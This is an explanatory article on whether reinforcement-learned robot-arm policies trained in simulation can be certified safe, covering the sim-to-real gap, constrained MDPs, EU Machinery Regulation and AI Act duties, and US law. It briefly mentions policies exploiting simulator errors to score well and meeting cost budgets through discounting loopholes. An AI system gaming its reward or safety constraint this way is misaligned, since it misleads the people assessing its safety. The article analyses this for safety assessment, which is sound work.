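# From simulated constraint satisfaction to certifiable safety of learning robots

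## The claim, the evidence and the steps between them

Engineers increasingly use machine learning to build robot controllers. They let a computer find the controller by trial and error, usually in a physics simulation, and then load it onto a physical robot. If the robot will work within reach of people, the firm that assembles the installation, the factory's safety officer or sometimes an independent body has to decide whether it is safe enough to switch on. They need evidence about injuries on the factory floor, but training yields a statistic about unwanted events in the simulation. Inferring the risk of injury from that statistic requires a chain of assumptions.

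### Robots that learn in simulation

The learned controller is a *policy*, a function that turns the robot's observations (joint positions, camera images, force sensor readings) into its next action, such as moving the gripper a few millimetres. Engineers often obtain a policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the learner has to perform both desirable and undesirable actions to find out which are which, so a robot near people can break safety requirements while it is still learning.

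In a *simulator*, those errors happen in software, where they hurt nobody. The simulator uses equations for mass, friction and contact to compute, step by step, how a modelled robot and its surroundings move under the policy's commands. Practice can also be much faster. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. A physical arm that makes 60 handovers an hour would need 694 days without a pause to make a million, with a person standing at the other end throughout.

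No simulator is exact, however. Real links bend, joints have play, parts wear, and friction varies with speed. Contact is especially troublesome because simulators replace the deformation of touching bodies with a simpler model, such as contact at a single point or a spring and damper. Most simulators also assume that commands take effect instantly, but real mechanical parts add a delay. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists this mismatch among the causes of failed transfer. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting such errors.

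The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in its simulator and on the physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the gap in performance as the absolute difference between the expected rewards in the two settings. For safety, the difference in how often harmful events occur is more informative, and it can be large even when the gap in reward is small.

Simulated people tend to be cruder than simulated robots. Human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational, so programmers usually settle for a simplified figure with preset movements and a few basic reactions. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for robots that hand objects to people, in which the receiver is a motionless model of a hand. A delivery counts as safe if the arm finishes its movement without touching that hand. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), an earlier set of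 simulated tasks, does include a person who moves and takes an active part in the work, with human safety as a main concern. That this was new in 2023 suggests that robot learning had long relied on simulations with little or no human presence.

### Robots that share a workspace

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for factory robots. *Robotics* (2025), the second part of that standard, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes, for use in automation. For a long time factories fenced these robots off from people, so an assessor had to show that the fence worked, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe.

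A robot that hands parts to a worker cannot stay behind a fence. Manufacturers sell arms for this kind of work as "collaborative robots", but ISO deliberately leaves the term out of the standard. Only an *application* can be collaborative, which includes the arm, the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. The danger depends partly on what the robot carries, since a small hot bolt can be more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues. So nobody can certify a policy as collaborative on its own. The policy is one component of the machine under assessment, and it may be acceptable with one gripper but not with another.

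The vocabulary of the assessment comes from a more general standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, such as the arm striking a wrist. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. What remains after the designer and the user have taken their protective measures is the *residual risk*, and it is never assumed to be zero: the standard requires "adequate" risk reduction, which means at least what the law demands, given the current state of the art. (A draft replacement for ISO's *Safety of machinery* is with ISO's members for comment, so the wording may change.)

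*Verification* establishes that a system meets its written specification, and *validation* establishes that it does its job in its intended use. For example, an engineer verifies a controller by confirming that it stops the arm at 50 newtons, as specified, and validates it by confirming that this limit keeps the worker at the bench from injury.

### One arm and two claims

Suppose engineers have trained a policy in simulation for a robot arm that hands parts to a standing worker 60 times an hour. The arm has 16 kg of moving mass and a payload of 2 kg. Training treats each handover as one *episode*. A successful handover earns a reward, and each episode also has a *cost*, which is 1 if the contact force on the worker exceeds a set limit at any moment and 0 otherwise. The engineers set a *cost budget*, $d$, and search for the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost stays within it.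 This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

When training has gone well, the engineers can make this claim:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[C] \le d$$

Here $C$ is the cost of one episode. Because $C$ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that a simulated handover exceeds the force limit. With a budget of 0.001, the claim is that at most one simulated handover in a thousand exceeds the limit.

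The safety officer has to be able to make a different claim: this application will not injure people beyond an accepted risk. The law points the same way, since the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to accidents, or to fit guards or protective devices where the risk persists. The distance between the two claims shows once the second is written for the same arm. Let $r$ be the expected number of handovers per hour in which the worker suffers an injury. Then

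$$r = 60\,(p\,h + q)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a real handover exceeds the force limit, $h$ is the share of those handovers that injure the worker, and $q$ is the probability that a handover injures the worker without exceeding the limit. Training in simulation yields an estimate of $p$, and only for the simulated arm. It yields no value for $h$ or $q$. Severity is missing as well, because a contact just above the limit and one at ten times the limit both cost 1, while an officer who might accept an occasional bruise would not accept a fracture at the same rate.

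The hourly rate also matters when the percentage of violations is small. In *ContactRL*, the nearest published counterpart to the example, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small arm in simulation to take small objects from a person's hand. The handover is in the opposite direction, and they discouraged hard contact through the reward instead of setting a budget. Their simulated hand was a flat plane with a mass of 0.5 kg, and their force limit was 50 newtons. With no safety term in the reward, 52 per cent of simulated episodes exceeded the limit. The best version of the reward reduced this to 0.2 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives one violation in 1,000 episodes, half that rate.) At 60 handovers an hour, 0.2 per cent is about one contact above the limit every eight-hour shift.

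Mulkana and colleagues then ran 360 handovers on the physical arm with 12 people, and the measured force stayed below 10 newtons throughout. In those trials, an extra layer between the policy and the motors scaled down any command that would have taken the arm's kinetic energy above 0.30 joules. The trials therefore tested the policy and the layer together, and they cannot show how the policy would have behaved alone.

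Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, distinguish three kinds of evidence. Formal evidence proves a property within an explicit model, statistical evidence bounds the probability of failure under stated assumptions, and empirical evidence records what happened in the scenarios tested. The 0.2 per cent figure is empirical. A formal argument supports the energy cap, but it covers only energy, and the inference from 0.30 joules to a contact force below 50 newtons depends on a value that the researchers chose empirically. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating evidence about one layer of a robot system as evidence about another. For example, a constraint on the policy does not establish that a monitor will intervene at the right moment.

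### Six premises

Eder and colleagues described this difficulty in 2014, before most of these methods existed. ISO was still drafting its technical specification on collaborative robots, and they pointed out that the draft approach required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before anyone used the robot. It also assumed that experts could predict every hazardous condition in advance. Robots that learn new tasks from their users on the spot fit neither assumption. One remedy they considered was to assess learned behaviour in a virtual workplace and transfer only what passed, provided that the models of the person, the robot and the workplace were accurate enough. Training a policy in advance and then freezing it, as the engineers in the handover example could do, removes part of the problem because an assessor can examine a finished product. The models must still be accurate,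 however, and that is only one of several conditions. An assessor has to accept six premises to get from "expected cost in the simulator is within budget" to "this application will not injure people beyond an accepted risk".

1. *The cost counts the harmful events.* In the example only excessive contact force costs anything. A heavy part that slips and lands on the worker's foot, or a sharp edge that cuts at low force, adds to $q$ and leaves the cost at 0, so the designer must either put such events into the cost or deal with them by other means.

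2. *The limit in the cost protects people.* Somebody chose the force limit. The premise is that contact below it does not cause unacceptable injury to the people who will actually stand at the arm, wherever on the body it lands, which is why standards set separate biomechanical limits for different body regions.

3. *The simulator predicts what the real robot does.* The budget holds for simulated handovers, and the premise carries it over to real ones, with real friction, real delays and a worker who moves. When Zhang and colleagues took four handover methods from simulation to 600 real trials with 30 people, success rates shifted by amounts between a loss of 9.5 and a gain of 8.1 percentage points; the premise needs a comparable check on harmful contact.

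4. *The tests are numerous enough for the rate claimed.* The rarer the harm in the claim, the more handovers it takes to support it, and the 360 real handovers in the *ContactRL* trials would amount to six hours of work for the example arm. The quality of the simulator matters here too: a theorem in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) implies that a larger sim-to-real gap raises the bound on how much data a test of the policy will need.

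5. *Whatever enforces the limit is itself dependable.* During real work something has to keep the force down, whether the policy alone, a filter that alters its commands or a monitored speed limit in the robot's controller. Sensors, wiring and software can all fail, so the failure rate of the protection becomes part of the claim.

6. *The claim still holds after the robot, the task or the policy changes.* A gripper wears, a supplier delivers a part with a different edge, a manager asks for 80 handovers an hour, an engineer retrains the policy to drop fewer parts. Evidence from before such a change carries over only if someone can show that the change makes no difference to the risk, and otherwise the assessor needs new evidence.

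## What the law asks for and who judges it

An assessor who accepts all six premises accepts a claim about injury. The legal form of that claim and who judges it vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, the main law from 20 January 2027 is the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive and applies directly in every member state.

### What the manufacturer has to claim

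Before the example arm starts work, its manufacturer has to sign an EU declaration of conformity. By signing, the manufacturer states that it has shown the arm meets every applicable *essential health and safety requirement*. These requirements are the mandatory design rules in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The arm has to meet them when people install and maintain it properly and use it as intended or in other reasonably foreseeable ways, which probably include grabbing the part before the arm has stopped.

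The annex does not set an acceptable number of injuries per hour. It defines risk much as ISO does and lists the manufacturer's steps in order: eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, protect people against the remaining risks, then inform users of any risks still left. The annex has no equivalent of a budget of 0.001 violations per handover, so engineers who want to defend that number have to take it from a standard or justify it in their own risk assessment. If the state of the art falls short of an objective in the annex, the machine must come as close to that objective as possible.

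Some requirements address harms that the cost in the example leaves out. The machine must not drop or eject a piece it holds, which includes the part that lands on the worker's foot. Its accessible parts must have no sharp edges likely to cause injury, as far as their purpose allows. The requirements also cover the psychological stress of working beside the machine. The policy itself falls under the requirement that errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. At 60 handovers an hour, a policy that presses too hard once in a thousand handovers does so about every 17 hours. The engineers therefore need either something that catches the error or an argument that the extra force is harmless.

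Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer may be a different firm from the one that built the arm. An arm without a gripper or a task cannot perform a specific application, so it counts as *partly completed machinery*. Its supplier issues a declaration of incorporation, which states that nobody may put the arm into service until the final machine has its own declaration of conformity. The integrator who adds the gripper, the policy and the workstation signs that second declaration for the complete machine. A factory that builds the installation for its own use has the same duties as an integrator.

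A machine already counts as complete if it lacks only the software for an application foreseen by its maker. So a supplier who sells an arm and gripper for handovers, but leaves the customer to load the policy, is probably still responsible for the conformity assessment.

### Standards, declarations and certificates

The essential requirements are broad, and standards supply the detail. A *harmonised standard* is a standard that a European standards organisation has adopted at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine conforming to the standard meets the essential requirements that the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*).

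The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard sets limits on contact force but has no method for validating a neural network, a manufacturer who follows it has a presumption about the force limits and must justify the rest separately. An ISO standard creates no presumption by itself, however widely engineers use it. According to the recitals, the Regulation's explanatory preamble, complying with a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer may use other technical solutions if its file demonstrates that they meet the requirements.

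The Commission was late in starting the list of standards for the new Regulation. The first decision was still to come in April 2026, according to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. The Commission intended to carry over the vast majority of the standards harmonised under the old directive, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report of that meeting by CECE, the association of construction equipment makers. Carrying them over helps with guards and emergency stops, but is likely to help less with learned behaviour, since EU legislators gave the old directive's gaps on artificial intelligence as one reason for replacing it.

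For most machines, the manufacturer alone carries out the conformity assessment. It compiles the technical documentation, ensures that production matches it, signs the declaration on its sole responsibility and attaches the CE marking. Legislators gave the manufacturer this role because it knows the design and production process in detail. The CE marking on a robot cell is thus often the manufacturer's own statement, which no outside body has checked. Public authorities may judge the claim later, and for at least ten years they can demand the documentation, including source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance.

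Some products need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has put forward to assess conformity under the Regulation. In one procedure, EU type-examination, the body studies the technical documentation, examines a specimen, carries out tests and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must tell the body about any modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it. For a single installation, such as a handover cell built for one factory, the manufacturer can choose unit verification instead.

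Annex I of the Machinery Regulation determines which manufacturers need a notified body. Manufacturers of products in Part A always need one. Manufacturers of products in Part B may self-declare conformity only if they have followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Part B includes person-detection devices and logic units that carry out safety functions, and both could protect the worker at the example arm. Industrial robots as such appear in neither part, so their manufacturers self-declare whether or not a harmonised standard exists.

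A component's certificate covers much less than the whole application. An integrator could buy a certified sensor and mount it where it detects the worker's hand too late. The robot cell would then be dangerous even though the sensor's certificate was still valid. Only the risk assessment for the whole installation covers how the sensor, arm, gripper and workpiece work together.

### When a learned policy needs an outside examiner

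Part A contains two entries on machine learning. The first covers separately marketed safety components that ensure safety functions and whose "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" comes from machine learning. The second covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, but applies only to those systems. Both entries require that the system ensure a safety function and that its behaviour be self-evolving. These two conditions give four cases for the example arm.

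| Role of the policy | Frozen before sale | Still learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the arm while separate equipment protects people | Manufacturer self-declares | Manufacturer self-declares, under extra rules for self-evolving control systems |
| Forms part of the protection | Unsettled | Notified body compulsory |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a *safety function* serves to fulfil a protective measure against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A conventional controller that stops the arm when it moves too fast performs a safety function. The policy that decides where to carry the part does not, because nobody relies on it to reduce the risk, even though a bad decision can push the gripper into someone's wrist.

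Now suppose the engineers remove the monitored limit and argue that the policy itself keeps the force down, as its cost budget shows. Training is then the protective measure, and the policy performs a safety function. If the engineers cite the budget as a reason the arm is safe, Part A may apply to the policy. Otherwise, the legal case for the arm depends entirely on the other measures, and the budget is useful mainly because those measures have to intervene less often.

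It is harder to tell whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving", because the Regulation does not define the term. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain programmed functions. They also refer to the intended evolution of a product's behaviour during its life cycle. Both passages suggest that the term describes a system that changes after sale, and a frozen policy does not change.

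The reasons given for requiring outside assessment, however, support requiring it for frozen policies too. The legislators name data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as characteristics that might make harm more likely and more severe. Freezing a policy removes neither its data dependency nor its opacity, because its behaviour still depends on its training data and an engineer still cannot read that behaviour off the network's parameters. The exclusion for programmed software also fits imperfectly, because nobody programmed the policy in the ordinary sense.

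Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in more testing, favours the wider reading. It counts a system trained before deployment as self-evolving if the system's design gives it the inherent capability to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. This criterion leaves it unclear whether a frozen handover policy qualifies, because the policy adjusts its movements to the position of the worker's hand without learning anything new.

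The Commission's official guide to the Regulation may settle in practice whether a frozen policy counts as a Part A system, though the guide will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page by a firm that sells compliance software, reported on 11 November 2026 that four chapters had been approved, but that the draft on AI safety functions did not yet have full approval even from the group editing the guide. Until it does, a manufacturer whose frozen policy protects people can treat the policy as a Part A system and go to a notified body, or self-declare and risk an authority's disagreement. It is simpler to have a conventional controller do the protective work. This avoids the dispute on either reading, although the narrower one would not require a notified body for a frozen policy anyway.

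If the policy does go to a notified body, the evidence from training belongs in the technical documentation. For autonomous machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, this documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes. That would include the simulator, the cost function and the trials on the physical arm. The Machinery Regulation sets no minimum for the simulator's accuracy or the number of trials, so the examiner has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

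The compulsory assessment also covers only the embedded learning system, according to the *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), general guidance for notified bodies from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. A notified body could examine a network that detects hands, for example, while the integrator alone judged the gripper, the workpieces and the layout of the bench. If a supplier already has a certificate for a learning component that it sells separately, the integrator does not need a second one merely for building the component into a machine.

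### Machines that change after sale

If a policy continues to learn, the manufacturer has further duties even if the policy performs no safety function. The risk assessment must cover hazards from any change in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. For self-evolving machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at all times so that it remains safe. Where appropriate, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they understand.

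The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. The example arm may learn a faster route to the worker's hand, but may not raise its own force limit to save time.

The control system must also keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If a self-evolving machine has software-based safety systems that make safety-related decisions, it must record data on those decisions and keep the data for one year. An investigator could use these records to find out which software version was running when a worker was hurt, but a record of a neural network's inputs and outputs may not explain why the network failed.

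A factory that retrains the policy may become the manufacturer in law. This happens if it makes a *substantial modification*, which is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that entail modifying the safety control system, or further measures to secure stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change must repeat the conformity assessment for the affected machinery.

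This test is narrower than the sixth premise. If the factory retrains the policy so that the arm makes 80 handovers an hour, a third more than before, the worker can expect a third more injuries at the same risk per handover. But the change is not substantial under the Regulation's definition if the existing protection needs no alteration. Member states can impose separate rules to protect workers who use machinery. The safety officer would also still need a new estimate of the risk, which a current CE marking cannot provide.

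### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its most demanding product rules to *high-risk* AI systems. For regulated products, an AI system is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product requires third-party assessment.

"Safety component" has a broader meaning here than in machinery law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Although its purpose is efficiency, it would count as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. By the same reasoning, a handover policy could be a safety component because its failure might drive the gripper into someone's face, even though a separate controller performs the safety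 function. The policy would still not be high-risk if the arm required no third-party assessment.

The Commission published that draft in May 2026, and the legislators changed the definition in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now ties a safety function to the purpose the provider intends. An AI system intended solely for automation or performance optimisation does not perform a safety function. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a system whose failure could endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, so the reasoning in the gas example still seems to hold.

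The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German occupational safety standards body, describes this as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. The Commission must now write the relevant requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what these acts must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

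The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products now start on that same date. The rules for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which is not about machinery, start on 2 December 2027. Machinery law will therefore be in force for up to about eighteen months before it must include the AI-specific requirements. A manufacturer who sells the arm with a learning safety function in February 2027 needs a notified body, but machinery law may not yet contain the detailed duties on training data.

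The guidance for that period also needs revision. A sheet from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery refers machinery examiners to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed it in November 2025, before legislators moved machinery out of the part of the Act on which the sheet relies. Until AI standards exist under machinery law, a manufacturer can use those harmonised under the AI Act and be presumed to meet the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

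### The employer's duty in the United States

In the United States, the main federal duty falls on the employer. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for industrial robots and relies on this clause and on general rules, such as those for machine guarding. A manufacturer can sell a robot arm without OSHA's approval and without signing anything like the EU declaration.

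The technical detail comes from ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American national version of ISO's revised standard for industrial robots. It is a *consensus standard*, meaning that interested parties agreed on it through a recognised procedure, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Following it helps an employer show that it took recognised precautions, but does not create a legal presumption of the European kind. OSHA can also use such a standard as evidence that an industry knew of a hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it.

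In the United States, the issue for the example arm is therefore whether the employer left a serious, recognised hazard in place. The general duty clause would probably not cover an occasional bruise, but it would cover a risk of fractures. The same rule applies whether the policy is frozen or still learning, though an employer would find it harder to explain why it trusted a policy that had changed since the last test.

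### Humanoid robots

An arm bolted to the floor usually has a safe state in which its controller has cut the power and the brakes hold it. But a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person beside it, which makes several essential requirements in the Machinery Regulation difficult to meet. Machinery must be stable enough to avoid falling over, and an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators. The Regulation permits an operational stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

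A humanoid could stand still in this way, but the people around it would then depend on its balance controller. If that controller is a learned policy, it arguably performs a safety function, even though its designers think of it as part of walking. If it also kept learning in use, a notified body would have to assess it.

ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, was still a draft in 2025, when ISO published its revised standard for industrial robots. Manufacturers can still sell humanoids in Europe without it. Humanoids are not among the listed categories, so a manufacturer whose humanoid has no learning safety function would declare conformity itself and describe in the technical file the specifications it used instead.

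The Commission can close this route by moving a category of machinery into Part A if the category presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or involves uncertain methods of risk assessment. Humanoids that work among people plausibly qualify on both grounds. But the Commission must also consider accident data for at least the preceding four years, and a new kind of machine has little such data.

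In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid robot developer, sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. His complaint describes the kind of measurement an assessor would want to see. He alleged that impact tests on one of the company's robots produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain, and he estimated that they were more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure responded that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

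These are one party's allegations, and a court could decide why the company dismissed him without deciding whether the robot was safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must include the results of its conformity tests in the technical documentation, which an authority can demand to see. American workplace law does not require such documentation before a robot goes on sale.

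## What a cost constraint promises

The first premise is that the cost counts the events that hurt people. To test this, an assessor needs to know which events the engineers assign a cost to, how they add up those costs, and how closely training keeps the total to the limit.

### The constrained problem

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) behind such a budget divides an episode into steps. At each step $t$ the policy $\pi$ chooses an action, and the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The problem is to find the policy that solves

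$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over all episodes the policy might produce. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards and costs.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general version, which has several costs, each with its own limit. Engineers could give the example arm one limit for excessive force and another for dropped parts. With a single shared limit, a policy could press harder and still comply by dropping fewer parts.

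For the arm, let the cost be 1 at the step when the contact force first exceeds the limit and 0 at every other step, so that the undiscounted total for a handover is still 0 or 1. Suppose the engineers choose a budget of 0.01, ten times looser than the one considered earlier. At 60 handovers an hour, this allows

$$60 \times 0.01 = 0.6$$

over-limit contacts an hour. That is about five in an eight-hour shift, and almost a thousand in a working year of 1,600 hours.

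The policy will probably use most of this allowance. When hurrying earns more reward but also causes more hard contacts, the best policy that meets the limit tends to reach it. In the simpler tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. An assessor should therefore plan for 0.6 contacts an hour and not expect the real figure to be much lower.

### How training enforces the budget

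A *Lagrangian method* puts a price on cost. Write $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost. The method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

where $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price. The computer runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and adjusts it to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then updates the price from the batch's measured cost $\hat{J}_c$, with a learning rate $\eta$:

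$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat{J}_c-d)\big)$$

If 30 of 1,000 simulated handovers exceed the limit, the measured cost is 0.03 and the Lagrange multiplier rises by $0.02\eta$. If only 5 do in a later batch of the same size, the multiplier falls by $0.005\eta$ and the policy can move faster again.

A fixed penalty is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a penalty of 1, it incurred very large costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

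An adjustable penalty weight avoids this choice but reacts late, because it rises only after the cost exceeds the budget. In one of the same experiments, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its budget until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the penalty weight. If an engineer stops training during such a surge, the final policy will be over budget.

The measured cost is also only an estimate from a sample. A policy that exceeds the limit in 1 per cent of handovers will average ten violations per 1,000, but four or sixteen in a single batch would not be surprising. A fresh test of the frozen policy is therefore better evidence than the training log.

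Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the network's parameters would alter reward and cost. It then looks for the change that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one, inside a *trust region*. Because the predictions are approximate, CPO shortens the step until estimates from the collected data satisfy the constraint. If the policy is already over budget and no step within the trust region would bring it back within budget, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

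Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one ideal update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one changes the expected cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the extra term is 1.4. The arm's cost per handover cannot exceed 1, so the bound excludes no possible cost here. The algorithm usually does far better than its bound, but the evidence that the policy stays within budget is then the measured cost, not the theorem. The working version also only approximates the update in the proof.

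CPO and Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with separate rewards and costs that OpenAI released in 2019, shaped early work in the field. Both are now used mainly for comparison. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how simulated budgets carry over to real robots, still included tests on Safety Gym, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO. For large robot models, researchers now mostly add a Lagrange multiplier to a general-purpose learning algorithm.

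### Severe contacts and late contacts

Suppose the arm's force limit is 50 N and two policies each perform 1,000 handovers. Under policy A, the peak force is 10 N in 990 handovers and 55 N in the other ten. Policy B is identical except that its ten hard contacts reach 1,000 N. Both have a cost of 0.01, so either both satisfy the constraint or neither does.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to yes-or-no safety verdicts in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark that scores simulated manipulation for safety as well as success. If the force ceiling is 200 N, a yes-or-no verdict treats contacts of 201 N and 500 N alike. *SafeVLA-Bench* instead uses a severity index that rises from 0 at the ceiling to 1 at twice the ceiling, and stays at 1 above that. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, while contacts of 500 N and 1,000 N both score 1.

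Engineers could instead define the cost as the number of newtons above the limit. Policy A would then have an average cost of 0.05 N per handover and policy B 9.5 N. This distinguishes the two policies, but a rare, severe impact can still have the same average cost as more frequent, milder ones. A policy that strikes with 1,000 N once in 19,000 handovers, about once in forty shifts, also has an average cost of 0.05 N. A safety officer might accept policy A's bumps but would surely reject this policy.

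Other aspects of contact force besides its peak are also worth constraining. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), recommends limits on how fast the force rises and on its impulse (force accumulated over time), with separate limits for different regions or phases of the task.

Discounting can give little weight to harm that comes late in an episode, and in a handover the contact usually comes at the end. *ContactRL* uses a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 150 steps, so an over-limit contact at step 150 adds only $0.99^{150}\approx 0.22$ to the total. If all the arm's hard contacts came that late, it could exceed the limit in 4.5 per cent of handovers and still meet a budget of 0.01. The worker would receive 2.7 over-limit contacts an hour instead of 0.6. In a task of 1,000 steps, a contact at the end would add only about 0.00004.

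Some methods constrain undiscounted cost instead. *ACPO* (2023) constrains the long-run average cost, which converts directly into events per hour. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the undiscounted total cost of each episode and uses discounting only inside the network that estimates cost.

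Even the meaning of $d$ varies between papers. *TRC* (2023) writes the limit on the discounted total as $d/(1-\gamma)$, which makes $d$ roughly an average cost per step. With $d=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted total is 1, so the arm could exceed its force limit in every handover. Readers of a technical file can't interpret a budget unless the engineers state which convention they used.

### Constraints on rare and extreme contacts

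Other constraints limit quantities other than the average cost. Let $F$ be the peak contact force in a handover, $F_t$ the force at step $t$ and $F_{\text{lim}}$ the force limit. The last column of the table assumes that the constraint holds on the real arm and that the force limit protects the worker.

| Constraint | Formula | Claim about injury it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]\le d$ | With a 0-or-1 cost and no discounting, excessive force injures the worker at most $60d$ times an hour on average |
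| Chance | $P(F>F_{\text{lim}})\le p_{\max}$ | Excessive force injures the worker in at most a share $p_{\max}$ of handovers |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(F)\le b$ | The worst contacts are, on average, too mild to cause a given injury |
| Every step | $F_t\le F_{\text{lim}}$ for all $t$ | Excessive force never injures the worker |

All four concern contact force only, and other harms need costs or limits of their own.

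For the arm's undiscounted 0-or-1 cost, the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint are equivalent. They differ when the cost counts every step above the limit. An expected cost of 0.01 could then mean a one-step contact in one of every 100 handovers, or a 100-step squeeze in one of every 10,000. A chance constraint limits how often either happens, but not how long the squeeze lasts.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst outcomes. He and colleagues use the standard definition, which for peak force is

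$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(F)=\min_{u}\left\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(F-u,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

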